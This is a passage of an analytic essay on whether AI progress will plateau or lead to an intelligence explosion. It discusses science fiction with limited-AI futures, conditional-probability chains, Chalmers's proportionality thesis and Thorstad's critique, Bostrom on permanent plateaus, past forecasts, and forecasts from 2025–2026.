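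Gizmodo's *The Singularity Backlash* found the same mood in steampunk, which gives the future nineteenth-century machinery, and in Robert Charles Wilson's *Julian Comstock*, where an America short of energy has gone back to old technology. In the television series *Firefly*, advanced planets coexist with backward ones. In Neal Stephenson's *Anathem*, a society rejects the singularity and benefits from doing so. Gizmodo linked the fashion to green politics and lower economic expectations. Those are good reasons to enjoy such a book, but they have no bearing on what computers will be able to do.

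The Mundane science fiction movement was stricter. Geoff Ryman, a Canadian novelist, and students at the Clarion West writing workshop proposed its manifesto in 2004. The novelist Rucker (2007) attacks the idea in *On Mundane SF* and lists the things that Ryman considered impossible, including time travel, telepathy and meetings with aliens. Later guidelines for a special issue of the magazine *Interzone* went further. Swann, another novelist hostile to the idea, quotes their list of things that don't exist today and may never exist, which includes "computer consciousness" and "brain downloading".

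Ryman's reasons were partly moral. In Locus' *Geoff Ryman* (2006), he credits the British writer Julian Todd with noticing that nobody was writing about oil or ecology, while stories of flight to the stars implied that people could use up one planet and move to the next. He also came to believe that writers should favour likely futures over unlikely ones, especially when an unlikely one matches all their hopes. In an editorial in *Mundane-SF*, Tidhar, Yarbro and colleagues asked for believable futures whose real subject is social change.

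Todd defended the movement in a comment on Rucker's post. He compared science fiction to a museum in Bangkok where every statue was of the Buddha in one of three postures, and asked whether artists might make something else for one week a year. Rucker called this the most cogent defence he had seen, but still held that science fiction is closer to surrealism than to prediction. He had also assumed that his own novel *Software*, in which people copy minds into robots, would count as Mundane, until a reader told him it broke the rules. Even people who wanted plausible futures didn't agree on what was plausible.

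Of all these writers, only the Mundanes limited AI because they thought the limits likely. Their rule is still little evidence that AI will stay limited, because they adopted it before anyone wrote the stories. The rule was also aimed at consciousness, and an AI that proves a famous theorem has the same economic effects whether or not it is conscious.

### What these motives do to the evidence

Suppose that nine out of ten space adventures would give people the decisive roles whether or not superhuman machines were coming. A forecaster could then learn nothing about whether the machines were coming by counting these novels. The same goes for stories about murderous superhuman machines, which exist partly because novelists need villains.

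Vinge is the clearest example of a writer whose fiction differs from his forecast. His two best-known novels depend on machines staying limited, but he said in 1993, 2005, 2007 and 2009 that a singularity was the most likely future if civilisation avoided disaster. His argument about software should be judged differently, because he made it outside fiction and gave symptoms that could show it to be wrong. Most of those symptoms have not appeared. How likely a story's future is and what the story can prove about a forecast are separate questions.

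Fiction's need for drama also leaves out undramatic futures. The computer scientist Donald Knuth, whom Willison (2023) quotes, knew of no novelist who had realised that a singularity would almost surely come after a period of very slightly intelligent machines, which millions of people could use at almost no cost. Knuth was mostly right, although Murray Leinster's 1946 story "A Logic Named Joe" has household machines that answer any question, and Vinge's *Rainbows End* (2006) is full of everyday digital assistants. A company that takes eight years to reorganise its accounts department around AI gives a novelist little to write about, but much of the economic change may happen that way. *Manna* is the main exception among the six stories, because its software spreads gradually from one restaurant chain to the rest of the economy.

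## What plateau futures show about singularity forecasts

A consistent story in which machines stay limited refutes the claim that a singularity must happen, but few people make that claim. Most forecasters who expect a singularity think that it is likely, or that it will happen unless governments or companies prevent it. Such a story is much weaker evidence against either of these views.

### Inevitable, probable or a matter of choice

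Some writers have come close to claiming that the singularity is inevitable. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) calls them "strong transformationalists" and includes Vinge among them. In 1983 Vinge wrote that nobody could yet predict the process that would bring about the singularity, but that the process was not important. By 1993 he was making the more careful claim that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will". *A Deepness in the Sky* is compatible with this claim, because superhuman machines are impossible where its characters live. In *Dune*, people could build thinking machines but choose not to, which contradicts it.

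But consistency is a low standard, since *A Fire Upon the Deep* is consistent even though nobody believes in its laws of physics. We can use a growth model to prove that automated research need not accelerate, for example when λ is smaller than β in Jones's equation, but we have to measure λ and β to find out whether the real economy meets that condition.

| | Can it show that a singularity is not inevitable? | Can it show that one is improbable? | Can it show that the outcome depends on choices? |
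|---|---|---|---|
| Story | Yes, if it is consistent | No | It can suggest which choices might matter |
| Scenario | Yes, if it is consistent | Only with evidence about how likely its assumptions are | Only if the choice would really have the effect described |
| Growth model | Yes, by proof | Only with measured values | Yes, if a policy would change one of those values |

*AI 2040: Plan A* describes a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments jointly delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The AI Futures Project recommends this plan but doesn't predict it. If the measures would work, the date of superintelligence depends on policy. That doesn't make 2040 a good forecast, because someone who thinks the two governments have a 5 per cent chance of adopting the plan should hardly change their expected date.

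### A forecast as a chain of conditions

The probability that an intelligence explosion, in Good's sense, transforms the economy by 2040 depends on several things happening. The table gives a probability for each, given that everything above it has already happened. These numbers are invented for illustration, though the 50 per cent for the strength of the loop matches the rough guess by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill for software alone.

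| Condition | Probability | Probability that everything so far holds |
|---|---|---|
| Money, chips and electricity keep growing for long enough | 80% | 80% |
| AI becomes able to do all AI research | 75% | 60% |
| The self-improvement loop is strong enough to accelerate | 50% | 30% |
| Governments don't stop it | 80% | 24% |
| The resulting AI takes over most physical work too | 60% | 14% |

None of these conditions is unlikely, yet the chance that all of them hold is only one in seven. This makes long chains a popular way to argue against dramatic forecasts. A sceptic could split the top row into separate conditions for money, chips and electricity, each with a probability of 80 per cent. The row's probability would then fall to 51 per cent and the final answer to 9 per cent.

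Splitting the row into three steps lowers the total only if the forecaster forgets to raise the individual probabilities. If the chance of all three going well is 80 per cent, each step should get about 93 per cent.

People also forget that conditions can have a common cause. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that AI skills carry over easily from one kind of work to another. If they do, each condition in a chain has a 95 per cent chance of holding, and if they don't, each has a 45 per cent chance. Any single condition then has a 70 per cent chance overall, but multiplying 70 per cent by itself gives the wrong probability for the whole chain.

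| Number of conditions | Multiplying 70% each time | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 34% | 47% |
| 5 | 17% | 40% |
| 10 | 3% | 30% |

This is because each success is evidence about the common cause, which is whether skills carry over easily. Once three conditions have held, skills probably do carry over easily, and the chance that the fourth holds is 90 per cent.

Correlation between the conditions can also make an explosion less likely. Governments are more likely to stop AI research if it is visibly accelerating, so a strong feedback loop lowers the probability that they will let the research continue. An estimate of that probability based on today's politics would probably be too high.

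Even if the five-condition chain fails, machines could still transform the economy after decades of ordinary progress. Suppose this alternative has a 60 per cent chance if skills carry over easily and 20 per cent if they don't, or 40 per cent on average. Adding it raises the chance of a transformation from 40 to 56 per cent. Treating the two routes as independent would give 64 per cent, which is too high, because if the chain fails, it is more likely that skills don't carry over easily and that the alternative will fail too.

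Vinge listed four routes to superhuman minds and gave their variety as a reason for confidence that such minds would arise. He acknowledged that three of the routes, all but improving human biology, depended largely on better computer hardware. A halt in hardware progress could therefore have blocked all three.

A forecast that the economy will not be transformed also depends on several steps, because every route to transformation must fail. In this example, the chance of that is 44 per cent. These figures are not predictions, but they show that counting the steps in an argument is a poor way to judge it.

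### Chalmers's proportionality thesis

Philosophers have argued at length about whether the self-improvement loop would be strong enough to cause an intelligence explosion. In 2010 David Chalmers proposed the proportionality thesis, that greater intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If so, a machine 10 per cent more intelligent than its designers can design one 10 per cent more intelligent than itself. At that rate, 73 generations produce a thousandfold gain, and if the generations are short, the result is an intelligence explosion.

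Chalmers thought that a 10 per cent improvement in one generation of AI would probably lead to an improvement of more than 10 per cent in the next. His evidence was that small differences between people can have large effects on what they design. For example, Alan Turing helped to invent the computer, while an average person would have designed nothing of importance.

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, objects to this example for two reasons. First, it comes from a single moment very early in computing, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries, so it can't show that the gains would continue through many generations. Second, using it as evidence about intelligence confuses intelligence with skill at design. Some of Turing's contemporaries were surely more intelligent than he was but couldn't have designed a computer, and his achievement suggests that his skill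 at design was far above average, not slightly above it.

Both objections seem right. METR's finding that AI has sped up progress at Anthropic is much better evidence than an anecdote about Turing, but it is similarly narrow because it covers only one company over about a year.

Thorstad also expects the gains to shrink more generally, because ideas get harder to find. For example, American regulators approved over forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. Even a small decline in the gain from each generation to the next can greatly limit the total. If Chalmers's gains were 10 per cent, then 9 per cent, then 8.1 per cent and so on, the machines would never become more than about 2.7 times as intelligent as at the start.

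Bottlenecks and physical limits would add to the problem. Intelligence also seems to grow much more slowly than computing power. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but few people would call computers 33 million times more intelligent. Thorstad thinks that the singularity is an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence, and that its defenders don't have it.

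The best reply is that their models already include ideas getting harder to find, as Thorstad acknowledges. What matters is whether the research workforce grows fast enough to make up for it. He cites an 18-fold fall in the productivity of chip research between 1971 and 2014 as a sign of trouble ahead. But chips became about a million times more powerful over nearly the same period. If the researchers had been programs running on those chips, their numbers would have grown far faster than the work got harder. The same history can therefore support either side, depending on who does the research. (It flatters the optimists somewhat, because better chips also need new factories.)

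The comparison with transistors is also a weaker objection than it looks, because the loop depends on computers doing more research, not on their becoming 33 million times more intelligent. Ten times as many artificial researchers are a larger workforce even if none of them is any cleverer.

Thorstad shows that Chalmers's thesis lacks support, which is a good reason not to take it for granted. But his argument doesn't justify his further claim that the falsity of the singularity hypothesis should be uncontroversial. The hypothesis he rejects is very strong. It combines Good's loop with something like Vinge's outcome, in which machines exceed people by as much as people exceed mice. Thorstad separates it from weaker claims about AI and the economy, which he considers contentious but worth taking seriously. Even if he were right about everything else, machines that only matched people could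 still transform the economy.

### Different readings of history

Fisher and Severini think disputes of this kind come mostly from different assumptions about whether intelligence needs a living brain, how far ahead it makes sense to look, and what shape technological progress takes over long periods. They think disagreements about the technology itself play a smaller part.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil's forecast shows how much depends on the assumed shape of technological progress. He accepts that every technology improves quickly for a while and then levels off in an S-shaped curve. But he believes that new technologies replace old ones, each on a steeper curve, so that progress as a whole keeps accelerating. Someone who agrees will treat a stall in today's AI models as a short wait for the next method. A sceptic can point out that nothing faster has replaced the ordinary passenger jet in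 sixty years. More data about today's models wouldn't settle this disagreement, because each side can explain whatever the data show.

Forecasts also depend on how much history people study. Jones starts from 150 years of steady American growth, and the slower of his simulations with Tonetti produces a gradual future. Roodman uses 12,000 years of world output, over which growth has sped up enormously, and gets a curve that goes to infinity.

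This is convincing for forecasts about the distant future and less so for the next two or three years. When researchers disagree about why Anthropic's progress sped up, the company's records of how it used its chips could show who is right, regardless of anyone's views on the course of history. Fisher and Severini wrote in January 2025, when much less of this kind of evidence existed.

Believing that a transformation is inevitable can help bring it about. A government that is certain somebody will build superhuman AI has a strong reason to build it first. A widespread expectation of a plateau might instead discourage the investment that progress depends on.

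### Whether a plateau would be an end or a delay

A five-year plateau starting in 2030 would mean something very different from a permanent one. In *The Future of Humanity*, the philosopher Bostrom (2009) considered a permanent plateau alongside extinction, endlessly repeated collapse, and a "posthuman" future in which the human condition changes fundamentally.

He found it implausible that technology would stop near its then-current level, because that would mean the fastest period of change in recorded history happened to end just then. It would also break long-running trends. At the pace of the previous half-century, the world economy would be almost fifty times richer by 2100 than when he was writing.

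A plateau somewhat above the present level avoids that coincidence but still needs a cause. Bostrom saw no law of physics that would stop progress there. Difficulty alone wouldn't stop it either, because people would eventually complete even a thousand hard steps if each one were possible. Difficulty would stop them permanently only if progress required something like an enormously complex system that tolerates no errors and that engineers can't build by trial and error or test one part at a time.

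Vinge's Age of Failed Dreams scenario depends on a similar obstacle. Developers have largely avoided it with neural networks because they can build them by trial and error.

Bostrom generalised the point in his Technological Completion Conjecture. He proposed that if research never effectively stops, people will eventually gain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. He noted that this could be false, since a technology might be physically possible but too difficult ever to develop. The conjecture also does not cover whether people would use the capability. Automation could therefore halt permanently even if the conjecture is true, for instance if people always insisted on human judges and nurses, although rising wages would make that increasingly expensive.

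A plateau in AI is much more likely to be permanent if a long failure would cause people to give up. Suppose AI has stalled, and in each decade there is a 20 per cent chance that somebody finds a way to restart progress. The stall then has a 33 per cent chance of lasting fifty years and an 11 per cent chance of lasting a century, and it is certain to end eventually. If the chance instead starts at 20 per cent and halves every decade, as researchers run out of ideas and funders lose interest, there is a 65 per cent chance that the stall never ends.

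Repeated collapse is even harder to sustain for ever, because its cause would have to be strong enough to destroy every civilisation but never strong enough to kill everyone. Bostrom expected such a cycle to end eventually, which counts against Vinge's Wheel of Time as a permanent condition.

Bostrom asked people who doubt a future technology whether they think it is impossible or only far away. The question is useful, but someone choosing a career may not care about the answer, because a sixty-year stall would last their whole working life even if it were only a delay in the history of the species.

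### The record of past forecasts

The historian Henry Adams noticed in 1904 that coal production kept doubling, and worked out a "Law of Acceleration" for technology in general. He later extended it to human thought and predicted, according to Fisher and Severini, that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. I. J. Good thought it more likely than not that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century.

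Vinge acknowledged this record in his March 1993 talk. He mentioned the writer Charles Platt's complaint that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, and gave definite dates so that nobody could accuse him of repeatedly postponing his forecast.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Adams, 1909 | Technological progress goes to infinity by 2025 | Wrong |
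| Von Foerster and colleagues, 1960 | Population goes to infinity in November 2026 | Wrong |
| Good, 1966 | An ultraintelligent machine by 2000, more likely than not | It didn't happen |
| Vinge, 1993 | The means to create superhuman intelligence by 2023 | No such intelligence by then |
| Vinge, 1993 | Superhuman intelligence between 2005 and 2030 | Undecided |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | The Singularity in the mid-2040s | Undecided |

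In March 2023, thirty years after Vinge's talk and a few months after ChatGPT came out, no AI surpassed people in every intellectual respect. None does in late 2026 either. AI can now prove theorems that no mathematician had been able to prove, but the best model still fails at most of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. Vinge could still be right about 2030. He based the forecast mainly on steady improvements in hardware, and most participants at a workshop he described had expected computers to match the brain's raw power between about 2002 and 2032.

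He predicted fairly well what the approach to the singularity would look like. He expected automation to move into increasingly high-level jobs, and he thought the decisive advance might surprise even the researchers responsible, who would believe they were only adjusting some parameters.

The failed forecasts in the table all gave dates that were too early, which is a reason to add some years to the next forecast. They are weak evidence that a singularity will never happen, because every forecast whose date has passed would have failed whether a singularity was coming in 2030 or never. Sceptics' forecasts about scaling also have a poor record.

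### What researchers expect now

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Seventeen described a similar path, in which AI first becomes very good at programming and then gradually takes over research. All but two were comfortable discussing an intelligence explosion as if it would follow naturally from this, but they disagreed widely about when it would happen and how fast. University researchers were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at leading companies.

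Researchers can call something a severe risk without thinking it probable, and these 25 people were not a random sample. Field and colleagues invited 182, chose some because they had published on self-improving AI, and found ten through personal contacts and recommendations. They also defined an intelligence explosion as self-sustaining exponential growth, which is less demanding than growth that keeps accelerating. The interviews are better evidence of which arguments researchers take seriously than of how many believe them. The subject has since moved into the mainstream. In September 2026, Chan and colleagues, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and senior figures from OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote about the possible consequences of an explosion.

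The AI Futures Project publishes the most detailed forecasts, whose dates have moved a long way in both directions. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, the project's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, had already moved his median date for an intelligence explosion from 2027 to 2028 when *AI 2027* was released in April 2025, and his colleagues expected it later. In December 2025, the group's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than its previous model had. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* gave the new date for superintelligence as 2034. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their dates had become only slightly earlier.

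Then METR published its report on Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, meaning roughly that a company would rather rely on its AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

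Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the group's own model had given less than a 4 per cent chance that by November AI would speed up progress as much as METR's report implied. A measurement that surprising may mean that the model is wrong, the measurement is wrong, or both.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, doubts the measurement. METR ruled out faster growth in computing power for training, but not for experiments. Anthropic would have had good reason to give its researchers more chips as AI made them more productive, and twice the usual amount could by itself have made progress 1.24 times faster. He also doubts that AI helps the company's researchers as much as they report. If it made each of them seven times faster, Anthropic should prefer losing 98 per cent of its researchers to losing its AI models. OpenAI researchers' answers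 to a similar question imply that AI speeds up overall progress by only 10 to 12 per cent, though he expects the true figure to be higher.

Tadepalli's other objection is that METR's evidence is about AI that does AI research, while the forecast is also about AI that does every white-collar job. Suppose the report doubles two people's probability of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, from 30 to 60 per cent. One thinks such a researcher would have an 80 per cent chance of leading to the automation of all white-collar work before the year ends, so their forecast for that automation rises from 24 to 48 per cent. The other puts the chance at 10 per cent, because AI would still lack data about other jobs, so their forecast rises only from 3 to 6 per cent. Both have responded correctly to the evidence, but their forecasts now differ by 42 percentage points instead of 21.

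Other forecasters are in between. Mowshowitz gives a somewhat less than 50 per cent chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, but would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, assuming nobody slowed development down. In *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) interviewed Christiano, who helped to invent the training method behind modern chatbots and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Christiano gives a one in three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year.

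Christiano also expects a plateau of sorts, which is consistent with expecting an explosion first. According to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), he told a Toronto audience that AI can't keep improving at its present pace indefinitely, but that there is no evidence of a slowdown in the next four years and another ten years of progress is reasonably likely.

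Most of these forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down, so they don't give the overall chance of the outcome. If, without a slowdown, AI has a 50 per cent chance of automating all white-collar work before 2028, and a slowdown that would prevent this is 20 per cent likely, the overall chance is 40 per cent. Lifland and colleagues published their forecast partly to make such a slowdown more likely. If they succeed, 2027 could pass without a superhuman AI researcher even if their forecast was sound.
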